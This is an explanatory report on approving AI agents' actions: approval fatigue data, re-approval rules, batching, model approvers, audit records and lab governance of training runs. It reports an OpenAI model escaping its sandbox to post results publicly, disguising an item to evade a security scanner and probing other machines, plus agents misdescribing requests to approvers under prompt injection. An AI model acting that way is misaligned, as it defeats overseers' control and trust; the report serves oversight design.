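In one case, the user had asked the agent to email a report to the user's boss, but the agent's request also copied in a stranger. The agent's description left out the stranger but was otherwise accurate. All 15 models approved the request when shown the description and refused it when shown the card. Even a careful approver couldn't have caught the problem from the description alone.

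Most refusals of harmless requests resulted from the test's design. To avoid using real content, the researchers filled messages and files with placeholder text such as "<report placeholder>", which appeared on the card but not in the description. The placeholder was the stated reason for 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those 88, the refusal rate for harmless requests would have been about 2%. The models would still have caught 92% of harmful requests if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss, so the placeholders don't explain the models' success with those requests. In real use, though, a more detailed card will also show approvers more harmless oddities to object to.

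The models did worst when the agent had replaced a value with another plausible one that was visible on the card, refusing 88% of those requests. This case is the closest to the changed supplier account, and the models did not have the approved value beside the new one. Showing both would probably help, but Kodathala and colleagues didn't test that.

#### AgentDojo, and an approver the card did not help

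The researchers also replayed tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark that mixes ordinary office tasks with hostile instructions. In 609 combinations of task and attack, the agent claimed to be doing what the user wanted while requesting something else. The approver was a simple program that compared what it was shown with the user's task. The attack succeeded 54% of the time when the program was shown the agent's description and 3% of the time when it was shown the generated card. The successes with the card came from actions that the gateway's rules allowed without asking for approval.

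A second approver program treated the agent's explanation as true whenever one was on the screen. The attack succeeded against it at a rate of 0.54 with or without the card. Removing the explanation from the card cut the rate to 0.05.

The language models behaved more like the first program. Removing the explanation changed at most two of each model's 34 decisions. A busy manager may behave more like the second program, so it seems safest to hide the explanation until she chooses to open it.

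Showing the approver only part of the action also let more attacks through than showing all of it. In the runs where the agent described its requests honestly, an approver with assumed error rates let through 20% of attacks when it saw only the payee and amount, and 6% when it saw the full card.

No people took part in any of these tests. The first program was a better reader than any person could be, the error rates in the last comparison were guesses, and the 34 requests were the researchers' own. The results are strong evidence that a description can leave out information the approver needs, but little evidence of how often a person would notice that information on the card.

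### How closely people read requests

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August, its figure was 97%. The company didn't explain the difference, and the figures may cover different users and kinds of request. Most requests are probably harmless, so a careful person would accept most of them too.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. Perhaps plans are more often wrong than single commands, or perhaps people read plans more carefully because they are rarer and easier to understand. If the second explanation is even partly right, people may also read re-approval notices carefully, since a notice about a changed bank account should also be rare and easy to understand.

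Many people turn off some or all approval requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either turned off Claude Code's permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The checks were off from the start in 25% of interactive sessions.

Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they take more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. The true level of care is probably lower, because these are self-reports from a sample recruited partly through the researchers' contacts and social media.

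Experienced users also supervise differently. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users do this more often but also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to rely less on approving actions and more on watching the agent. That is reasonable for code, where a developer can stop the agent and restore an earlier version. It would work badly for instant bank transfers, because the money has gone by the time the manager interrupts.

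#### What the controlled study found

The best evidence on fatigue comes from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points in a session, not one person over time, but a drop of more than two-thirds is still large enough to take seriously.

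Even at a 5% catch rate, asking about account 6431 would be worth more than it costs, but it would be weak protection for a 4,800-euro payment.

Incident reports suggest similar problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31, some of them among the same 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Incident reports leave out cases where someone read a prompt and prevented the damage, so they can't show how well review works in general.

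### Fewer requests, better chosen

The obvious remedy for fatigue is to ask less often. Wang and colleagues note that one coding task can produce dozens of prompts, and few of them can be worth a developer's full attention. For the accounts team, the runtime could let the agent correct internal notes without approval and ask only about accounts, amounts and new suppliers.

This gives up protection against every action the runtime no longer prompts for. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who becomes more likely to approve with each prompt. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the gateway prompted for every action, 62% when it prompted for none, and 31% when it prompted only for amounts and new payees. Actions that no longer triggered a prompt accounted for 25 of those 31 percentage points. The small advantage over prompting for everything depends on how fast the approver tires,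 which the researchers had to assume.

Fewer requests don't guarantee better decisions either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on every action. A second saw only the actions that a model had not already allowed. The third wrote four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

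| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The person, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model first, then the person | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The person's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

In the second group, the model sent all seven unrequested actions and only three of the others to people for approval, but people still approved nearly half of the seven. Well-chosen prompts are not enough if the approver doesn't compare the action with the original task.

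The people who wrote rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which mostly postponed their decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. That rate may be high partly because anyone who had chosen "never" saw no prompt. Having written a rule may also have made people feel protected. Setting the rules took time too, and Yan found no reliable saving in total time compared with deciding every action.

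The study provides little evidence about fatigue over weeks, because the decisions for the whole day took about two minutes. Also, not every approval was a mistake. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, although the task didn't require it. Without that action, the approval rates are still about 32%, 40% and 61%.

Software can also ask less by learning from earlier answers. If the manager has approved ten changes to notes, the runtime could stop asking about notes. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may just mean the user is tired. The runtime could propose a rule after the tenth approval and let her accept or reject it, but it shouldn't create the rule silently.

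### Batching

The runtime can collect 12 changes and show them to the manager together at four o'clock, instead of interrupting 12 times. This suits small changes that can wait, particularly when they are all the same kind. For example, a list of new payment dates is quick to read, and an odd date stands out.

When changes are batched, the approver may overlook a serious one, such as a new bank account on the eighth line of a list of dates, and approve it with the rest. Account changes should have their own notice, and she should be able to refuse one line without refusing the whole batch. Binding approval to each line separately also helps, because a later change to one payment then cancels only that payment's approval.

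Batching also delays questions that the agent needs answered before it can continue. People may also dislike waiting until the end. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm at points during a task rather than once at the end.

### Limits on repeated requests

An agent that keeps asking for approval may eventually get it from a busy person. Kodathala and colleagues found no limit on such requests in any of the seven agent runtimes where they could measure this. In five of them, a single model turn created 20 pending requests. Microsoft's toolkit accepted 50 because its design leaves the limit to the operator.

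ASU limits each session to one waiting request and six calls a minute, and each user to three waiting requests across all sessions. The gateway also merges identical requests and locks the agent out after three refusals. Without these limits, repeated requests succeeded every time against a simulated approver who sometimes missed differences. The limits reduced this to 45% to 60% of the time, because each remaining request was still another chance for the approver to make a mistake.

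Limits therefore help, but not enough to make up for careless reading. They also hinder legitimate work. An agent with four real supplier changes would have to wait for each answer before sending the next request, and an agent refused three times for unrelated reasons would stop until someone unlocked it. Batching the requests reduces the waiting. To make such lockouts less likely, the runtime could count only refusals of similar requests, such as repeated attempts to pay 6431.

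### Letting a model answer

A model doesn't tire as people do. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode's catch rate stayed level however long the session was. It caught 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the human testers approved. The testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total only to 943.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the sessions and found serious harm, which the user hadn't explicitly asked for, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode and may have been doing different work in each, so the gap can't all be attributed to auto mode.

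A model lacks the approver's private knowledge. The manager can phone the supplier, or remember that its owner mentioned a new bank last week. Models can also be wrong about whether an earlier approval covers a new action, as auto mode's misses showed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

A model and the manager can divide the work. The model could approve corrections to notes and refuse payments that break a clear rule, but it would have to pass every new bank account to the manager. She would then get perhaps one request a week, about something she is better placed to judge than the model is.

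A system with a model approver also needs a way to stop when the approver repeatedly blocks the agent. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude normally looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If there is no user to ask, it ends the session.

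## Rules and records in laboratories and companies

A runtime stops only for changes that someone has written a rule about. For other changes, much depends on how the developer has trained the model to behave when a task goes beyond what the user approved. Companies also have to decide who may approve a change and what record to keep of it.

### What developers tell their models

The Model Spec, in which OpenAI (2025) describes how its models should behave, includes advice on limiting the harm from a model's mistakes by controlling side effects, staying within bounds, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. It also uses an agreed scope of autonomy, which resembles a standing permission. The agent makes decisions inside the scope, and the user decides anything outside it.

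Instructions rarely cover everything. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, an agent should fill in the missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects in the real world. The accounts agent can usually do both. For example, it can choose the wording of an internal note without asking, because the wording has little effect.

They conflict over the new bank account, which could be mistaken for a detail the manager left open. Controlling side effects should take priority, since the company may not get the money back. OpenAI ranks instructions from sources such as OpenAI itself, developers and users. A supplier is none of these, so its letter is a claim about the account, not an instruction to change it.

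Anthropic's rule for the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is stricter, and would make account 6431 unauthorised because the agent chose it. OpenAI's advice is for the agent doing the work, while Anthropic's rule is for a model that checks it, so the difference doesn't show that Claude is more cautious than OpenAI's models. An agent that treated all its own choices as unauthorised would hardly finish anything. A checker can use the stricter rule because it reviews only some of the actions.

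### A model that went beyond its instructions

A model might not follow such advice, especially during a long task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was built to work alone for very long periods and that the company had released only to its own staff, for limited, monitored use.

In one test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a real improvement. Its instructions were to post the result only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it instead followed the contest's rules, under which entrants submit results publicly on GitHub. A sandbox should have prevented the submission. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then submitted the result, whereas earlier models had given up.

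The user had named one destination and ruled out the others, which left no detail to fill in. The contest's rules looked like part of the task, just as the supplier's letter looks like part of paying an invoice. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it.

In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked the first attempt, the model disguised the blocked item. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

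OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. Hossain and colleagues' monitor addresses the same problem, but their agents had read misleading text, whereas the model OpenAI describes was pursuing its assigned task. That model also treated a refusal as an obstacle to get around. This is another reason the manager's refusal to pay account 6431 should cover every later attempt to pay it.

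### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It had found that its models retained instructions less well over long sessions, and training the model to retain them helped it follow them for longer. The company also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. If the monitor detects signs that the model is getting around a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false. The alert is in effect a request for re-approval, which a rule based on a list of fields would not have triggered.

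OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the earlier sessions. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no counts, so the improvement could be modest or very large. The replays were also inexact, because the model doesn't always repeat its behaviour.

The low-severity misses included these:

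- The model started a second coding agent in a mode that skips approval prompts, although it didn't need that mode.
- It explored other machines for no good reason, and tried unsuccessfully to reach some that belonged to other employees.
- It issued a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop, but the command timed out.

These ratings seem to reflect how little harm resulted. The first miss looks more serious when judged by its effect on the approver's authority, because the approver has no say in anything an agent does once it runs without approval prompts.

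By July, several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention. That is encouraging, but the company was still adjusting the safeguards to interrupt people less, so the version in use differed slightly from the one it had tested.

The scanner incident was easy to diagnose because the model wrote down its intentions, and a later model might not. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company now measures how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's training guidelines also advise against letting automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Otherwise the model could learn to keep its plans out of the text that monitors read.

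### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A model's failure to stay within its authorised scope can also stop its release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) said that the company dropped the plan because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI said it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

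The decision shows that the company takes the problem seriously, but it gives little indication of how often the model failed. An agent that exceeds its scope in one task out of 10,000 is unreliable in some sense, but an accounts department could probably manage it with ordinary checks. The department should not use an agent that does so in one task out of ten.

Qu and colleagues' benchmark is more useful for comparing agents because its design and failure rates are published. The OpenAI incidents are better evidence of what a persistent model may try in situations nobody designed as a test.

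### Who may approve a change

Schrock's draft forbids whoever proposes an action from approving it. With agents, it can be hard to tell who the proposer is. Suppose the manager tells the agent to use account 6431, the agent prepares the payment, and she approves it. Formally, the agent proposed the payment and the manager approved it, but she made both decisions. For large payments, the company should count whoever instructed the agent as a proposer and ask someone else to approve.

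The list of fields that trigger re-approval also needs a named owner. If the manager who answers the requests owns the list, she has a reason to shorten it whenever she is busy. It would be better for the company's financial controller to own the list and for the manager to suggest changes.

An approval may also need to be confirmed again when the approver changes jobs. If the manager moves to another department on Wednesday, her earlier approval of one exact payment due on Thursday can reasonably stand, because she had the authority when she gave it and the payment has not changed. Her standing permissions should lapse when she leaves unless her successor confirms them, because they would otherwise let the agent act for months on the judgement of someone who no longer has that responsibility.

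### A record of what changed

A signed receipt shows what the manager approved. It doesn't show the changes that the runtime let through without asking her, so the company needs a record of those too. For invoice 118, the record might contain two changes:

| Entry | 13 October | 14 October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved proposal | 4,800 euros to 2207 on 15 October | The same |
| Change | The agent corrected a typing error in the internal note | The agent replaced account 2207 with 6431 |
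| Source of the change | The agent's own check | A letter with new bank details |
| Asked again? | No | Yes |
| Reason | The note is not a listed field | The account is a listed field |
| Who decided | The runtime, using version 3 of the list | The finance manager |
| Decision | Keep the approval | Refuse 6431 and pay 2207 |

The entry for 13 October is worth keeping, even if it may look trivial, because nobody saw the runtime make that decision and a mistake could be found only in the record. An auditor could read a sample of such entries each month. If one of them involves a wrong invoice number, the controller knows that the list needs another field. The version number shows which rules applied at the time, so an old decision doesn't look careless if the list later changes.

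The agent should not be able to edit the record. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends storing transcripts of agents' work during training so that each entry can be written only once. This helps investigators and prevents accidental edits. Such storage also preserves false entries, so the runtime should fill in the record from the stored payment, not from the agent's account of it.

### Pegasus AI Studio

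*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies several of these ideas. Scientists use it to run workflows, which are large computations split into many jobs, on computers shared by several users and projects. Agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI write the workflows, submit them and repair them after failures.

The system has three levels of autonomy:

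| Level | What the agent may do |
| --- | --- |
| Assist | Answer questions and propose changes, which the user then makes |
| Approve (the default) | Edit files in the user's workflow and data folders, but ask before writing elsewhere or submitting a workflow |
| Autopilot | Act without confirmation |

The developers have not yet moved any kind of action to autopilot. Experience with the system led them to refine the default level in two ways. The agent must always ask before it writes outside the project folders, because such a write could alter its own permission settings. It must also ask before each submission, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine shell commands, so that a user who is tired of small prompts can't accidentally give up the decision to commit shared computers to the work.

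#### A repaired workflow

The rule on submissions is stricter than the any-difference test, because the agent must ask again even when it resubmits an identical workflow. One case study shows why this can be worthwhile. A scientist was reproducing the images of the black hole in the galaxy M87, and the first two runs failed because three of the four software packages the workflow needed had not been built properly.

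The agent read the error logs and identified the missing packages. With the user's approval, it rebuilt them, fixed three more problems, checked that the software in each package would load, and resubmitted the workflow. The third run completed all 55 jobs in 8 minutes 34 seconds, less than an hour after the first failure. The user had typed only two prompts in the chat.

The agent had changed the software that produced the images, and that change deserved a new decision even though the scientific task was the same throughout. A repaired package can load correctly and still give different results, so approval of the first run was not enough for the third.

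In another case study, an analysis of gravitational waves, a single approved submission ran 350 jobs. Much of the plan the user approved was in files that the agent could edit without asking. The approval prompt therefore needs to show what has changed since the last run, or the user may see a familiar name and not realize that the work is different. Before planning the run, the system checks each edited script for syntax errors and readable settings, but these checks would not catch a wrong formula.

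#### Whose action it was

Every agent runs under the user's own account, with a new scheduler credential for each session. This gives each job an owner and prevents the agent from using any resource that the user couldn't. However, the scheduler records the agent's jobs as the user's, so its log alone can't show which of them submitted a job. A company that wants to separate proposers from approvers would also have to record whether the user or the agent submitted each job.

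The central store keeps the text of prompts and the arguments of tool calls only for users who have opted in. For everyone else, it keeps only usage figures, though the system separately keeps ratings and a short history of what followed each failed run. The workflow database still shows what ran, but an investigator might not be able to find the exact command that a user approved. This is a fair concession to scientists' privacy, but an accounts department couldn't make it, because it has to be able to explain its payments.

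#### Evidence for wider permission

After a failed run, the system records whether the user asked the agent for help, whether they ran the workflow again and how the new run ended. It then asks the user only whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. Thareja and colleagues want this kind of evidence before they let agents resubmit repaired workflows unattended.

This is a better reason to widen a permission than a long series of approvals, because it measures whether the work succeeded and not just whether someone approved it. It could still miss a repair that worked but went further than the user wanted, so the question should also cover whether the agent did anything the user would have refused.

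The developers had collected no answers when they published the paper. Most users so far have been the developers and collaborators who already know the software, and the developers chose the case studies. The paper shows that the approval rules work with real tasks, but it can't show how carefully an ordinary scientist reads submission requests after receiving many of them.

### When a model's approval has to be reopened

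Laboratories also approve models for training and for release, and what they approved can later change. A developer may train a released model further, connect it to new tools or discover that it can do something nobody expected. A digest of the model's file would detect further training, but the file changes constantly during a training run, so the digest would soon stop matching. The decision to reopen an approval therefore has to depend on capabilities, risks or incidents.

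#### Legal duties

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The developer doesn't need the state's permission for the release. It must judge whether a modification is substantial, just as a runtime must check whether a change to a payment is material.

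OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company handles this law and the EU AI Act together. Its risk assessments cover models released to outsiders and, in some cases, models used only inside the company, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight.

According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has to revise its report on a model under EU rules if further training changes the model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. The integration condition is especially relevant to agents, because a model connected to a company's bank account can do more damage than the same model connected to a search engine.

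Blockport adds that the company must consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. This works like a weak expiry date for the report, because the model can stay in use during the review. The EU's code of practice, which covers such updates, is voluntary, but companies that sign it use it to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act, so the line between law and commitment is less clear than in California.

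#### Voluntary commitments

OpenAI set its own stricter rules on reopening a decision. The April 2025 edition of its *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability before deploying it. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, the company must also reduce the risks of developing it, whether or not it plans a release.

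A new finding about a model can undermine an approval that was sound when given. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra models might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. It began to require its strictest security for work with those models and said that many training and evaluation jobs would stay paused until they met the new standard. It moved safety and alignment work to the secured systems first. Under Schrock's draft, a change in a company's approval policy can likewise undermine an earlier approval of a payment.

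OpenAI was also responding to an incident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts, on the company's latest models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller runs provided more evidence about the model's behaviour. Staff assessed some of the paused work job by job before it resumed.

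Help Net Security also reports that the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming to light. If the alert suggests a serious breach of security, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff should therefore pause the activity if they are still unsure, just as a payment should not be made if a manager hasn't responded. But a model could continue for up to an hour before the pause, which is about as long as the NanoGPT model took to get out of its sandbox.

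OpenAI can act much faster once someone has decided to stop a model. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, says a central control can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. It also says OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September.

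#### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full argument, backed by evidence, about the risks of an activity, as used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Because the requirement would apply to continuing a run, approval at the start would not last until the end.

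*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes OpenAI's proposed safety guidelines for training frontier AI. Under them, several senior managers, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews.

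Under this arrangement, the research manager may both propose a run and review it. The veto limits the problem, since a manager who wants the run to go ahead can't outvote the head of safety. The arrangement is stronger in this respect than the 2025 framework, under which the company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can reject an internal advisory group's recommendations. However, every reviewer named in the report works for the company that wants to train the model.

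OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and the guidelines a first version. The Indian Express points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's use inside the company or its release. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

The triggers differ in what they reopen and in who can enforce them:

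| Event | What it reopens | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release of a substantially modified model | The public report on the model | California law |
| New capabilities from further training, or a riskier integration | The model report | EU rules |
| Six months since the last review | The question of whether the model report is still accurate | EU rules |
| Evidence of a critical capability | Permission for training and internal use | OpenAI's policy |
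| Move to the next stage of deployment | The safety review | OpenAI's policy |
| An urgent alert that nobody acknowledges in time | The training run, which pauses automatically | OpenAI's guidelines |

Reopening one decision may mean reopening others. 杨 reports that the guidelines say a developer should be able to find everything that later used a misaligned model. If a laboratory used a model to write training data for a second model, and then found that the first had been breaking its instructions, reviewers would need to look at the second model again. Its file would not have changed since its approval, but they had approved it on the assumption that its training data was sound.
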